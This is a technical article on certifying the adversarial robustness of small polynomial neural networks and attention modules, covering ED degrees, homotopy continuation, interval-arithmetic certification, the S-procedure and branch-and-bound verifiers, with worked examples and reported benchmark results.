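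x²y² − 3x² − 3y² + 5 = 0

The curve has degree 4, so the bound from the degree alone is 16. The mixed volume gives a smaller bound of 12, and for the input (0.025, 0.2) the curve has 12 critical points, all real.

For lightning attention, however, the sparse count is no lower than the generic one. Lindberg, Monin and Rose (2023) proved in *The algebraic degree of sparse polynomial optimization* that, under mild conditions, the count for generic coefficients depends only on the Newton polytopes of the original polynomials, not on which monomials occur inside them. The polynomial defining an attention boundary generically contains a constant and the cube of every input. The exponents of these N + 1 monomials are the corners of the Newton polytope of a full cubic, so the sparse count is again 3(2^N − 1).

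The shortfall must therefore come from relations between the coefficients, since the missing monomials account for none of it. With two tokens, no cubic monomials are missing. For two tokens of dimension two, T has 20 coefficients but depends on only eight numbers, the entries of M and A. A fairer benchmark would have to account for such relations, as the calculations above do for small modules.

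### Finding critical points by monodromy

Alexandr and colleagues computed the counts in the table with a *monodromy* method, which starts from one critical point and uses it to find others. The first critical point comes from choosing a point x on the boundary and a number λ, then setting the input to u = x + λ∇B(x), so that x satisfies the critical equations.

The method now moves the input along a closed loop through complex values and follows the critical point as it changes. When the input returns to u, the critical point need not return to x. For example, if a in the equation z² = a starts at 1 and goes once around zero, the solution that starts at z = 1 moves halfway around zero and ends at z = −1. Each loop permutes the critical points of u, and the method adds any it has not already found to its list. If the boundary is a single irreducible piece, some loop leads from any critical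 point to any other, so the method will find them all after enough loops.

The program stops when several loops in a row find no new critical points. This rule is a heuristic, because no loop can show that the list is complete. Suppose that 38 of 39 critical points are on the list and that each loop permutes all 39 at random. A loop then misses the last one with probability 1/39, and five loops in a row miss it with a probability of about one in 90 million. But actual loops are not random permutations, and the program may repeatedly lose a critical point that is numerically difficult to follow.

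The counts in the table are therefore lower bounds unless there is a separate argument that nothing is missing. Lindberg and colleagues note that numerical methods can certify the solutions they find, but that ruling out further solutions requires an upper bound from theory. Breiding and colleagues explain that the list is complete once interval arithmetic has confirmed as many distinct solutions as the mixed volume allows. That check does not work for attention, because the mixed volume is 45 and there are only 39 critical points.

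A trace test could check whether any solutions are missing. It tracks the sum of the solutions found as the equations change in a controlled way. If that sum does not change linearly, some solutions are missing. For example, the parabola y = x² meets the line y = s where x = √s and x = −√s. The sum of the two solutions is always zero, but either one alone follows a square root as s changes. *Sparse trace tests* extends this idea to sparse polynomial systems. For the smallest modules, the hand calculations of 7, 12 and 39 already check the counts independently.

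### Real critical points in a sample of 15,000 inputs

Alexandr and colleagues also studied how many critical points are real for a module with ED degree 17, which has two tokens of dimension two and a = d′ = 1. In this case T is a linear form times a quadratic form, as it is for a single token of dimension four, which has ED degree 21. But here the quadratic form is built from XXᵀ, so it is tangent to the sum-of-squares quadric at four points at infinity, which lowers the ED degree from 21 to 17.

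They sampled 15,000 inputs on slices through the input space and counted the real critical points of each. Every input off the discriminant has 17 complex critical points, and the non-real ones come in pairs, so the number of real ones is odd and therefore at least one. An odd count does not prove that the computation is correct, because the program might miss a whole pair.

The ED discriminant divides the slices into regions, and in one of these regions nine of the 17 critical points are real. Sampling maps the regions without the equation of the discriminant, but it can miss small regions between the sampled inputs and any region that the slices do not cross. It therefore does not rule out inputs with more than nine real critical points.

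## Certifying small trained networks by finding every critical point

Given every critical point for an input, a verifier can discard the non-real ones, and the distance from the input to the nearest remaining point is the robustness margin. Alexandr and colleagues built a verifier that finds the critical points by homotopy continuation and tested it on trained networks with eight inputs. It detected every adversarial example they had planted. Its certificates are not proofs, because the numerical method can lose critical points and the critical equations can miss the nearest boundary point.

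### Following roots from one equation to another

Homotopy continuation starts from an equation with known roots and gradually changes it into the equation of interest. Alexandr and colleagues illustrate this with the cubic

F(x) = x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0

which has the roots 2 and 1 ± i√3. Their start system is G(x) = x³ − 1 = 0, whose roots are the three complex cube roots of 1. A parameter t, which runs from 0 to 1, blends the two equations:

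H(x, t) = γ(1 − t)G(x) + tF(x)

The constant γ is a non-zero complex number. H has the roots of G at t = 0 and the roots of F at t = 1. As t goes from 0 to 1, each root moves along a path, and the method follows all three.

With γ = 1, the first step from the root x = 1 is easy to do by hand. H is then x³ − 4tx² + 8tx − 7t − 1, and differentiating H(x(t), t) = 0 gives the speed of the root:

dx/dt = −(∂H/∂t)/(∂H/∂x)

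At the start this is 3/3 = 1, so for a step of 0.1 in t, the *predictor* moves x from 1 to 1.1. That is not quite a root of the new equation, so the *corrector* holds t at 0.1 and applies Newton's method, which gives 1.0924 and then 1.0923. The next step starts from there, and at t = 1 the path reaches the root 2. If the corrector does not converge, the software retries with a shorter step. For several equations, the Jacobian matrix replaces ∂H/∂x.

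Both the predictor and the corrector divide by ∂H/∂x, so they fail where two roots merge. With γ = 1, no roots merge in this example, but they do if G = x² − 1 and F = x² + 1. The blend is then x² − 1 + 2t, and its two roots merge at zero when t = 1/2. Any other positive γ only changes the t at which they merge. If γ is not real, they never merge, because a double root at zero requires γ(1 − t) = t, which no real t satisfies.

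In general, a random complex γ avoids all collisions before t = 1 with probability 1. HomotopyContinuation.jl, the package Alexandr and colleagues used, draws γ from the unit circle, according to its *Start Systems* documentation. When γ is not real, the paths run through non-real points even if both ends are real. A verifier needs only the real endpoints, but the method has to follow every path to the end to find them.

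### How many paths there are

A start system needs at least as many solutions as the target system. The simplest choice, which HomotopyContinuation.jl's *Total Degree Homotopy* describes, has one equation x_i^(d_i) = a_i for each unknown, where d_i is the degree of the i-th target equation. The number of paths is the product of these degrees. For a boundary of degree d in n dimensions, all n + 1 critical equations have degree d, which gives d^(n+1) paths. With eight inputs, that is 512 paths for d = 2 and 19,683 for d = 3.

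Most of these paths run off to infinity or end at singular points of the boundary rather than at critical points, since the ED degree is at most 16 for d = 2 and 765 for d = 3. Breiding and Timme's tutorial *The point on a variety that minimizes the distance to a given point* finds the nearest point on the cardioid using equations with a total degree of 12, but the cardioid has only three critical points.

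A *polyhedral* start system takes into account which monomials occur in the equations. It is the default in HomotopyContinuation.jl, according to the package's *Choosing a start system*. The number of paths is the mixed volume of the equations' Newton polytopes. If the boundary polynomial contains every monomial up to degree d, this equals the ED degree of a generic hypersurface, which for eight inputs is 16 when d = 2 and 765 when d = 3. In their work on mixed volumes, Breiding and colleagues proved that every path leads to a critical point when the boundary polynomial's coefficients are generic.

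### The certification algorithm

The algorithm takes a network, an input u and a radius ε. It proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on u to find the predicted class c, and set the estimate of the margin to infinity.
2. For a rival class c′, write down the critical equations for the boundary f_c = f_c′.
3. Choose a start system and a random γ, and follow every path from t = 0 to t = 1.
4. Keep the endpoints whose imaginary parts are smaller than a fixed tolerance, and treat them as real.
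5. If the nearest of these is closer to u than the current estimate, replace the estimate with its distance.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other rival class. If the final estimate is greater than ε, certify the input. Otherwise, report it as not certified.

Alexandr and colleagues call an input *falsified* if the verifier finds a boundary point within the radius. Anyone can check this by running the network at a point slightly beyond the boundary. A certificate is harder to check because it depends on there being no nearer critical point.

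If the solver returns no real endpoints, the estimate stays at infinity and the algorithm certifies every radius. This is correct when the boundary has no real points, but the algorithm cannot distinguish that case from one in which the solver has lost every real endpoint.

### A benchmark with planted adversarial examples

Verifiers are difficult to test because the true margin is usually unknown. Alexandr and colleagues followed SoundnessBench, an earlier benchmark whose designers train networks to misclassify chosen points close to some of the inputs. A verifier that certifies one of those inputs is wrong.

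All the networks had eight input coordinates, two classes and one hidden layer. The layer had 6 or 10 units, the activation was t² or t³, and the radius was 0.2 or 0.5, which makes eight combinations. For each combination, Alexandr and colleagues drew 20 random inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1 and gave them random labels. For half of the inputs, they also planted an adversarial example in a random direction, at a distance of 98% to 100% of the radius. They then trained a network for 5,000 epochs to give the 20 inputs their labels and the ten planted points the opposite labels.

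The verifier falsified all 80 inputs with a planted example. It also falsified 34 of the 80 "clean" inputs. These falsifications are not errors, because a clean input can have an adversarial example that nobody planted. The table shows the results for the clean inputs, the ED degree from the formula for one hidden layer, and the average time per input.

| Hidden units | d | Radius | ED degree | Clean inputs falsified | Seconds |
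|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.2 | 12 | 60% | 0.045 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 12 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 16 | 30% | 0.033 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 16 | 50% | 0.034 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.2 | 189 | 20% | 5.80 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 189 | 40% | 5.44 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.2 | 765 | 30% | 4.61 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 765 | 50% | 4.46 |

Each percentage is based on only ten inputs, so the differences between rows mean little.

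The perfect score on planted examples is good evidence against frequent errors, but it cannot exclude rare ones. If the 80 cases are treated as independent, a verifier that fails on 3.7% of such inputs would have a 5% chance of passing them all. The test also checks only the verdict. The boundary has to cross the segment between the input and the planted example, and the nearest boundary point is usually closer still. A verifier that misses the nearest point but finds another within the radius gives the right verdict with the wrong margin. A lost path would matter for the 46 certificates that the verifier issued for clean inputs, but the benchmark has no known answers for those inputs.

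Alexandr and colleagues did not run any other verifier on these networks, so we can't tell from the times whether finding every critical point is competitive. An obvious alternative for the quadratic networks is to compute the margin from the roots of a single polynomial in λ, of degree 12 or 16.

### Why four times as many critical points took less time

For the cubic networks, going from 6 to 10 hidden units raises the ED degree from 189 to 765, but the average time falls by about a fifth. This is probably because the time depends more on the number of paths than on the number of solutions, though Alexandr and colleagues do not give path counts to confirm this.

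Even with six hidden units, the boundary polynomial generically contains every monomial of degree at most 3 in the eight inputs, so both widths give 765 paths with the polyhedral start system and 19,683 with the total-degree one. All 765 polyhedral paths lead to critical points in the wider network, but 576 of them diverge in the narrower one. The solver may need extra steps to recognise divergence, which could be why the narrower network is slower.

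If this is right, there are two ways to speed up the verification of the narrower network. One is to rotate the coordinates so that the boundary depends on only six of them, which leaves a problem with 189 paths. The other is to solve the critical equations once for a random complex input and use those solutions as the start system for every real input, which helps because a verifier checks many inputs against the same network. HomotopyContinuation.jl's documentation recommends this approach for any system that must be solved repeatedly with different parameters. The number of paths per input then equals the ED degree.

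Neither change helps if the ED degree is too large. A cubic network with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units has 3,145,725 critical points. At the benchmark's rate of about 6 milliseconds per path, finding them all would take more than five hours for one input and one rival class. The true time would probably be longer, because each step along a path would require solving a larger linear system.

### How a lost path becomes a false certificate

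Alexandr and colleagues call their certification algorithm exact. Following all paths perfectly in exact arithmetic would find every isolated solution with probability 1, but the software takes finite steps with rounded numbers. Where two paths pass close to each other, the predictor can land nearer to the wrong one, and the corrector then converges to that path. As a result, two computed paths end at the same solution, and another solution is missing from the list.

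For the ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1 and the input (0, 0.5), the real critical points are at distances 0.5, 1.5, 2.08 and 2.08. If the solver loses the nearest one, the algorithm reports a margin of 1.5 and wrongly certifies every radius from 0.5 up to 1.5. A lost path can raise the reported margin but never lower it, so any resulting error makes the network look more robust than it is. Too strict a tolerance for imaginary parts can have the same effect, because rounding errors can make a real solution look non-real.

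Diverging paths increase the risk of missing solutions. In their attention experiments, Alexandr and colleagues found that these paths caused numerical instability and made the solver drop valid solutions, so they used monodromy there, a safeguard that the certification algorithm lacks.

Careful researchers have lost solutions in this way. An earlier study reported 92,736 solutions to a system of 22 equations from the design of mechanical linkages. Breiding, Rose and Timme (2020), in *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic*, found 92,752 and proved that all of them exist, so the earlier study had missed at least 16.

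### Proving that the list is correct and complete

The proof uses interval arithmetic, which computes with intervals instead of single numbers and rounds every result outwards, so the interval always contains the true value. *Krawczyk's method* uses these intervals to prove that a root exists near a numerical approximation.

Suppose that the solver returns 2.01 as a root of the cubic F above. The slope of F near this point is about 4, so we consider the simplified Newton step

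N(x) = x − F(x)/4

A number is a root of F exactly if N leaves it unchanged. Let I be the interval from 1.9 to 2.1. Interval arithmetic on the slope of F, written as F′(x) = (3x − 8)x + 8, gives values between 3.17 and 4.77 on I, so the slope of N is between −0.193 and 0.208. Since N(2.01) is about 2.000, the mean value theorem implies that N maps all of I into the interval from 1.977 to 2.022, which lies inside I. N therefore has a fixed point in I, and this point is a root of F. Because its slope is small, N also brings any two points of I closer together, so I contains only one root.

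The order of the calculation affects the range that interval arithmetic gives. Writing the slope as 3x² − 8x + 8 gives a wider range, from 2.03 to 6.03, because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent. HomotopyContinuation.jl therefore rearranges polynomials automatically to reduce the number of operations.

For systems with complex solutions, the intervals become boxes. If the method proves that a box contains exactly one root and that the root's complex conjugate is in the same box, the two must be equal, so the root is real. If some coordinate's imaginary part is nonzero throughout the box, the root is not real. These tests replace the tolerance in step 4 of the certification algorithm. To be cautious, a verifier can treat any root that passes neither test as real.

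This check is fast. In an example from geometry, Breiding, Rose and Timme certified 3,264 real solutions in less than three seconds, whereas an older program took more than 36 hours. The package has a built-in command for the check. HomotopyContinuation.jl's *Certification* gives an example with 18 solutions, four of which appear to be real, and notes that these counts are heuristic until the command confirms them.

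To show that the list is also complete, a verifier needs an upper bound on the number of solutions. The ED degree formulas provide one, because they give the generic number of regular solutions, which is also the maximum. For a cubic network with eight inputs and six hidden units, a verifier that certifies 189 distinct critical points has found them all. If it finds only 188, it should withhold the certificate and try again, for example with a different γ.

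Given a complete list of critical points, the verifier computes an interval containing the distance to each real one. If every interval lies above ε, this proves that there is no adversarial example within distance ε. Breiding and colleagues use the same idea to enclose the minimum distance. If one interval lies below all the others, it contains the minimum.

Alexandr and colleagues could have applied this check to their benchmark, since the ED degree of every network in it is known. They do not report how many critical points they found for each input, which would have shown whether any were missing. The check is not yet available for many deep networks and attention modules because their ED degrees come from numerical computation. Using such a number as the upper bound would be circular if the computation had missed solutions.

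### A cusp that the equations miss

Even perfect path tracking does not help if the nearest boundary point is singular, because such a point does not satisfy the critical equations. A small cubic network can have this problem. Its three hidden units output x³, (y + 1)³ and (y − 1)³, and the difference between its two class scores is

B(x, y) = (y + 1)³/6 − (y − 1)³/6 − x³ − 1/3 = y² − x³

The boundary y² = x³ has a cusp at (0, 0), and the rest of it lies to the right of that point. The cusp is therefore the nearest boundary point to the input (−1, 0), and the margin is 1. The network assigns (−1, 0) to class 1 and (0.01, 0), just beyond the cusp, to class 2, so (0.01, 0) is an adversarial example.

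To find the critical points, write the points of the curve as (s², s³). Setting the derivative of the squared distance from (−1, 0) to zero gives

s(3s⁴ + 2s² + 2) = 0

The factor s corresponds to the cusp, which the critical equations exclude. The other factor is positive for every real s, so its roots are all non-real. The certification algorithm therefore finds four critical points, discards them all and leaves its estimate at infinity. It then certifies the input for every radius, although the true margin is 1. The same error occurs for every input (−1, q) with q between about −1.72 and 1.72.

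Almost any change in the output bias removes the cusp, but the numerical difficulty remains if the change is small. If B is y² − x³ − 10⁻⁶, the boundary is smooth and its nearest point to (−1, 0) is (−0.01, 0). This point satisfies the critical equations with a multiplier λ of 3,300. If the change is 10⁻⁹ instead, λ is 333,000. A solver that treats very large values as a sign of divergence may discard the solution that determines the margin.

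One remedy is to put the multiplier on the other side of the equation. In their work on mixed volumes, Breiding and colleagues write the critical equations as ∇B(x) = λ(u − x), so every singular boundary point is a solution with λ = 0. For the nearly singular boundary above, the new multiplier is about 0.0003 instead of 3,300. But at a singular point, the derivatives of B are all zero, so the Jacobian of the system has a row of zeros. Krawczyk's method requires an invertible Jacobian, so it fails there. A verifier can search separately for points where B and its gradient are both zero and add them to the list of candidates.

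Comparing the number of solutions with the ED degree also reveals the problem in this example. A cubic network with two inputs and three hidden units generically has nine critical points, but this one has only four. Three are missing because of the cusp. The curve y² = x³ + β has seven critical points when β is not zero, and three of them converge to the cusp as β approaches zero. The other two are missing because of the curve's behaviour at infinity, and their absence is harmless. A verifier that requires all nine would therefore never certify this network, even for inputs where the nearest boundary point is smooth and the algorithm's margin is correct.

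## Finding the nearest adversarial example without counting

A verifier that lists every critical point needs only one of them. Other methods prove, without listing the critical points, that no adversarial example lies within a given distance, so a large ED degree doesn't necessarily slow them down. For quadratic networks with one hidden layer, such a method computes the margin quickly for every input. The problem becomes NP-hard if the network's degree rises to three or if the maximum norm replaces Euclidean distance, but a verifier can still succeed on many individual inputs.

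### A margin from a single identity

For the input (3, 0), the ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1 has four critical points, two of which are not real. The following identity gives the margin without solving for any of them:

(x − 3)² + y² + 2(x²/4 + y² − 1) = 1.5(x − 2)² + 3y² + 1

The left side is the squared distance from the input plus twice the score difference B = x²/4 + y² − 1. The right side is never below 1. At an adversarial example B is negative, so the squared distance is greater than 1. The right side equals 1 only at (2, 0), which is on the ellipse, so the margin is exactly 1.

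The factor 2 is a multiplier, and other multipliers give weaker bounds. For any μ ≥ 0, the squared margin is at least the smallest value of (x − 3)² + y² + μB, which is 9μ/(4 + μ) − μ. This bound is 0.8 for μ = 1, 1 for μ = 2 and about 0.86 for μ = 3. The best μ is twice the λ of the critical equations, because the gradient of the squared distance is 2(x − u).

The input (0, 0.5) is a harder test, because a local search can get stuck at the bottom of the ellipse, three times too far away. This input is inside the ellipse and its adversarial examples are outside, so B now enters with a minus sign:

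x² + (y − 0.5)² − 0.5(x²/4 + y² − 1) = 0.875x² + 0.5(y − 1)² + 0.25

The squared margin is therefore 0.25, and the nearest point is (0, 1). The bottom of the ellipse never enters the proof.

### Why this always works for quadratic boundaries

The *S-procedure* is a theorem about two quadratic functions, q₁ and q₂. Suppose q₁ is negative somewhere. Then q₂ ≥ 0 at every point where q₁ ≤ 0 if and only if some multiplier μ ≥ 0 makes q₂ + μq₁ non-negative everywhere.

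The argument above proves one direction. The other is surprising because neither function has to be convex. It relies on Lloyd Dines's 1941 theorem that the pairs of values two quadratic forms take together make up a convex set in the plane. If no pair lies in the forbidden quadrant, a line separates the set from that quadrant, and the line's slope gives the multiplier.

*Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) uses the S-procedure to compute margins of quadratic networks with two classes. It takes q₁ = B, with the sign of B chosen so that B is positive at the input u, and q₂ = |x − u|² − s. The squared margin is the largest s for which a multiplier exists.

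A quadratic polynomial is non-negative everywhere exactly when its symmetric coefficient matrix has no negative eigenvalues. For the ellipse and the input (3, 0), this matrix has the rows

(1 + μ/4, 0, −3)

(0, 1 + μ, 0)

(−3, 0, 9 − μ − s)

The task is to make s as large as possible while keeping the matrix's eigenvalues non-negative. Because the matrix depends linearly on the unknowns, this is a *semidefinite program*. Such programs are convex, so every local optimum is global, and standard solvers reach any desired precision in polynomial time. With n inputs the matrix has n + 1 rows, but the only unknowns are still s and μ.

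The eigenvalue condition also explains why the earlier shortcut for hyperbolas picks the root λ that keeps every denominator 1 + 2λσ_i positive. With μ = 2λ, these denominators are the eigenvalues of the upper-left block of the matrix. After one eigenvalue decomposition, a verifier can therefore find the margin by searching over the single number μ. A network with 784 inputs may have 1,568 critical points, but this search computes only the nearest one.

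Numerical errors are also less dangerous here than in homotopy continuation, where losing a path can make the reported margin too large. As long as the verifier recomputes s for the μ it is given and rounds s down, an inaccurate μ only makes the bound too small. If B is positive everywhere, s can grow without limit, which proves that there are no adversarial examples.

### Training with the S-procedure

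Kuelbs and colleagues mainly wanted to train robust networks. They used the activation function 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47, a quadratic they fitted to ReLU. For each training example, the loss depends on the worst score within Euclidean distance r of that example. The S-procedure turns each worst score into a matrix condition, so the training problem becomes one semidefinite program. They proved that this program has the same optimum as the original, non-convex problem if the network has enough hidden units.

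On a breast cancer dataset, this robust training and standard convex training both reached 99.3% accuracy on unmodified test inputs. When an attack changed every coordinate by 0.9, the robust network kept 76% accuracy and the standard one 15%. On radar data from the ionosphere, robust training lowered accuracy on unmodified inputs from 83% to 80%, but raised accuracy under an attack of size 0.25 from 52% to 65%. The attack takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, so a stronger attack could lower all the accuracies measured under it.

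The computed distances do not depend on the strength of any attack. On the breast cancer data, the average distance from correctly classified test inputs to the boundary grew as r increased to about 1.5, while accuracy stayed above 99%. When r exceeded 2.3, the balls around examples of different classes overlapped so much that the network predicted a single class, and the program for the distance became unbounded.

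Kuelbs and colleagues also replaced the last two layers of a ResNet-18 image classifier with a quadratic network and trained the new layers on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Under an attack that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, accuracy was 31%, compared with 17% for a ResNet-18 trained on all the images with another robust method. Because the earlier layers are not quadratic, the S-procedure gives a distance between feature vectors rather than the combined classifier's margin, which is a distance between images.

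### The same boundary in the maximum norm

The speed of this method depends on the norm as well as on the degree. For three inputs, take the score difference

B(x) = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + 1.2

and the input 0. The identity |x|² + 2B(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² + 2.4 shows that the Euclidean margin is √2.4, about 1.55.

In the maximum norm, the inputs within distance δ form a cube. B is linear in each coordinate, so it has a minimum at a corner of the cube. That minimum is 1.2 − δ², at the corners where two coordinates have one sign and the third has the other. The margin is therefore √1.2, about 1.10. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ corners, and finding one that minimizes B is NP-hard.

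*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) studies this problem for *polynomial threshold functions*, which predict one of two classes from the sign of a polynomial. A two-class polynomial network is such a function, with B as its polynomial. For degree 1, moving each coordinate by δ in whichever direction lowers B gives the exact answer in linear time.

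For degree 2, they use a semidefinite program that replaces each coordinate with a vector of length at most δ and each product of coordinates with a dot product. In the example, three vectors of length δ at 120° to each other make every dot product −δ²/2, so the program's lower bound for B is 1.2 − 1.5δ². This is positive only for δ below about 0.89. The program therefore can't certify radii between 0.89 and 1.10, although the classifier is robust there.

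Awasthi and colleagues proved an upper bound on this gap. With high probability, their algorithm either certifies that there is no adversarial example within δ or finds one within Cδ√(log n), where C is a constant. To find one, it projects the vectors onto a random direction, which keeps the value of the polynomial high enough but may push some coordinates outside the original cube. A factor much smaller than √(log n) would improve on the best known algorithm for quadratic programming over the corners of a cube, a well-studied problem. Awasthi and colleagues left open the case of polynomials of degree 3 and above.

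They also adapted the program to a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units and tested it as an attack on images of handwritten digits. It found adversarial examples for 244 of 800 images on which a standard gradient attack had failed. Each program took about 200 seconds to solve. The experiment supports the use of semidefinite programs in attacks, but it doesn't test the guarantee for degree 2.

For ReLU networks, Euclidean distance is no easier to work with than the maximum norm. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) showed that every failure of robustness in the maximum norm has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The argument relies on linear constraints and does not extend to Euclidean distance. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) concludes that the computational complexity of questions about inputs depends on the activation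 function. For quadratic networks with one hidden layer, it also depends on the norm.

### What changes at degree three

For a cubic boundary, a constant multiplier gives no proof over the whole input space, because far from the input a cubic polynomial takes negative values large enough to outweigh the squared distance.

Restricting the proof to a ball around the input can help. The previous section described a network with B = y² − x³, for which the homotopy algorithm wrongly certifies the input (−1, 0) at every radius because the nearest boundary point is a cusp. Within distance 1 of this input, x lies between −2 and 0, and the squared distance plus μB is at least (x + 1)² − μx³. The minimum of this expression over that range is a lower bound on the squared margin. It gives bounds on the margin of 0.61 for μ = 1, 0.85 for μ = 10 and 0.95 for μ = 100. These approach the true margin of 1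 but never reach it, because the gradient of B is zero at the cusp. Unlike the homotopy algorithm, this method never certifies a radius that is too large.

With many inputs, even checking such a bound is difficult. A standard approach is to search for a way to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, using polynomial multipliers. This search is again a semidefinite program, but for a cubic boundary with 784 inputs, its main matrix generally has more than 300,000 rows.

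No method can be fast for every cubic network unless P = NP. This follows from a reduction like the one Yurii Nesterov used in 2003 for cubic forms on a sphere. Take any graph with at least one edge, and give the network one input x_i for each vertex and one input y_ij for each edge. Let the score difference be

B = √(2/27) − (the sum of x_i x_j y_ij over all edges)

One hidden layer of cubes can compute this, because each product is a combination of four cubes:

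24abc = (a + b + c)³ − (a + b − c)³ − (a − b + c)³ − (−a + b + c)³

To find the margin at the input 0, first fix the x_i. The sum is then largest when each y_ij is proportional to x_i x_j, which leaves the problem of maximising the sum of x_i²x_j² over the edges. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the maximum depends only on ω, the size of the largest clique, meaning the largest set of vertices that are all joined to each other. Working out the constants gives

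margin = (1 − 1/ω)^(−1/6)

The margin is about 1.122 if the largest clique has two vertices and 1.070 if it has three. Computing margins for cubic networks is therefore at least as hard as finding the largest clique in a graph, which is NP-hard. Moderate precision is enough to tell the possible values apart, so the problem remains hard even if small errors are allowed.

More general verification problems are harder still. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites a theorem of Wurm that exact verification is ∃ℝ-complete for every non-linear polynomial activation, which makes it as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The theorem covers squaring, but it is consistent with the fast method for quadratic networks because a Euclidean margin between two classes involves only one quadratic polynomial and a ball. In general, even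 one hidden layer of squares can compute many quadratic polynomials at once, and conditions on all of them together can encode any polynomial system.

### Branch and bound

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a verifier may still handle the inputs that arise in practice. In 2022, Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues presented what they describe as the first verification algorithm for a related type of network, in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*. These networks have no activation functions. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output, coordinate by coordinate, by 1 plus a linear function of the original input. With N layers, the scores are polynomials of degree N.

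The algorithm uses the maximum norm, so it has to decide whether the score difference g is positive throughout a box. It uses gradient descent to look for a low value of g and separately computes a lower bound on g over the box. If gradient descent finds a value of zero or less, the input is not robust. If the lower bound is positive, the box contains no adversarial example. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the box in half along its widest side and repeats the process on each half.

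The lower bound comes from *α-convexification*. If coordinate z_i ranges from l_i to h_i, the algorithm replaces g with

g(z) + α · (the sum of (z_i − l_i)(z_i − h_i) over all coordinates)

Every term of the sum is negative or zero inside the box, so the new function is never larger than g. If α is large enough to cancel the most negative curvature of g, the new function is convex, and gradient descent finds its true minimum.

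A polynomial in one variable shows how splitting improves the bound. Let g(z) = z⁴ − z² + 0.35 on the interval from −1 to 1, where its minimum is 0.1. The second derivative is never below −2, so α = 1 is enough. The convex lower bound on the whole interval is z⁴ − 0.65, whose minimum of −0.65 is too low to show that g is positive. Splitting the interval in half raises the minimum to −0.12 on each half. Splitting it into quarters gives 0.04 on the outer two and 0.16 on the inner two, which proves that g is positive on the whole interval without using the number of critical points.

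On a box with side lengths w_i, the convex function is below g by at most α times the sum of w_i²/4. Halving every side divides this maximum gap by four but produces 2ⁿ boxes in n dimensions, so the method is practical only if the first bounds are good. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values. If each can change by up to 1/255 in either direction, the initial gap is at most 0.047α, and doubling the allowed change quadruples this limit.

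For images with many inputs, the matrix of second derivatives is too large to store. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compute α from products of this matrix with vectors, which they obtain directly from the network's weights. They compared their algorithm with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, on networks of degree 2 with 16 hidden units. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 1/610, their algorithm took 1 second on average and Gurobi took 328, and both verified the same number of images. Gurobi ran out of memory on STL10, whose images have 27,648 input values. But for some larger changes, Gurobi settled every image while the new algorithm ran out of time on a few.

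They also tested convolutional networks of degree 2 and 4. The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly and the algorithm verified. The upper bound excludes only images that were misclassified or had a known adversarial example.

| Dataset | Degree | Largest change | Verified | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 0.015 | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| MNIST | 4 | 0.026 | 92.9% | 94.8% |
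| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 1/255 | 44.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2/255 | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 1/255 | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 2/255 | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| STL10 | 4 | 1/255 | 21.7% | 21.9% |

A simpler method that only passes intervals through the network verified no images in any of these cases. The new algorithm was slow on large images, averaging about 41 minutes on STL10, and it did not scale to high degrees.

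These results do not translate directly into Euclidean margins. A change of at most δ in each of n coordinates has a Euclidean length of up to δ√n, so the margin in the maximum norm can be as small as the Euclidean margin divided by √n, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. The choice of norm also affects how hard the margin is to compute. In Euclidean distance, the degree-2 networks with 16 hidden units would generically have an ED degree of 64, and the S-procedure would give their margins in polynomial time.

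### Is the ED degree a measure of difficulty?

Alexandr and colleagues argue that most work on verification treats difficulty as a property of particular algorithms. A slow run may be due to a poor heuristic, a bad starting point or an inefficient program. The ED degree depends on none of these, and for many architectures a formula gives it before training, so a designer can compare networks without choosing a verifier. Alexandr and colleagues describe the ED degree as an upper bound on the complexity of the optimisation problem and propose studying verification difficulty as a mathematical property of a class of models.

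The ED degree bounds the number of nonsingular candidates for the nearest point and largely determines how much computation it takes to list them all. Writing the nearest point's coordinates as exact algebraic numbers would also usually require polynomials of this degree. But a verifier only has to show that the margin is greater than ε, and an approximation is normally enough for that.

None of this is a lower bound on the time that verification takes. The scaled Fermat hypersurface, which serves to prove the ED degree formulas, is a clear counterexample. Let the boundary be

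c₁x₁⁴ + … + c_n x_n⁴ = 1

with positive, generic coefficients, and let the input u be outside it. The critical equations are x_i + 4λc_i x_i³ = u_i. For every λ ≥ 0, each of these has exactly one real solution, which moves towards zero as λ grows. A verifier can therefore find the one λ that puts x on the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval. The region inside the boundary is convex, so this x is the nearest point. With 784 inputs, the search takes a fraction of a second, although the ED degree is about 2 × 10³⁷⁴.

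This network is one of many exceptions. If the activation is t⁴ and every hidden unit pushes the output towards the same class, B is convex, and finding the margin of any input with B > 0 is a convex optimisation problem. Such networks form a set of positive measure in the space of weights, and almost all of them have the full ED degree. But they are rare among random networks with many hidden units, and the problem is not convex for inputs on the other side of the boundary.

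The ED degree also leaves out quantities that affect other verifiers. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with degree 4, doubling the allowed change widened the gap between the verified percentage and its upper bound from 1.2 to 14 points, although the boundaries, and therefore their ED degrees, stayed the same. The size of the box, the curvature of the scores and the distance from a tie all affect branch and bound.

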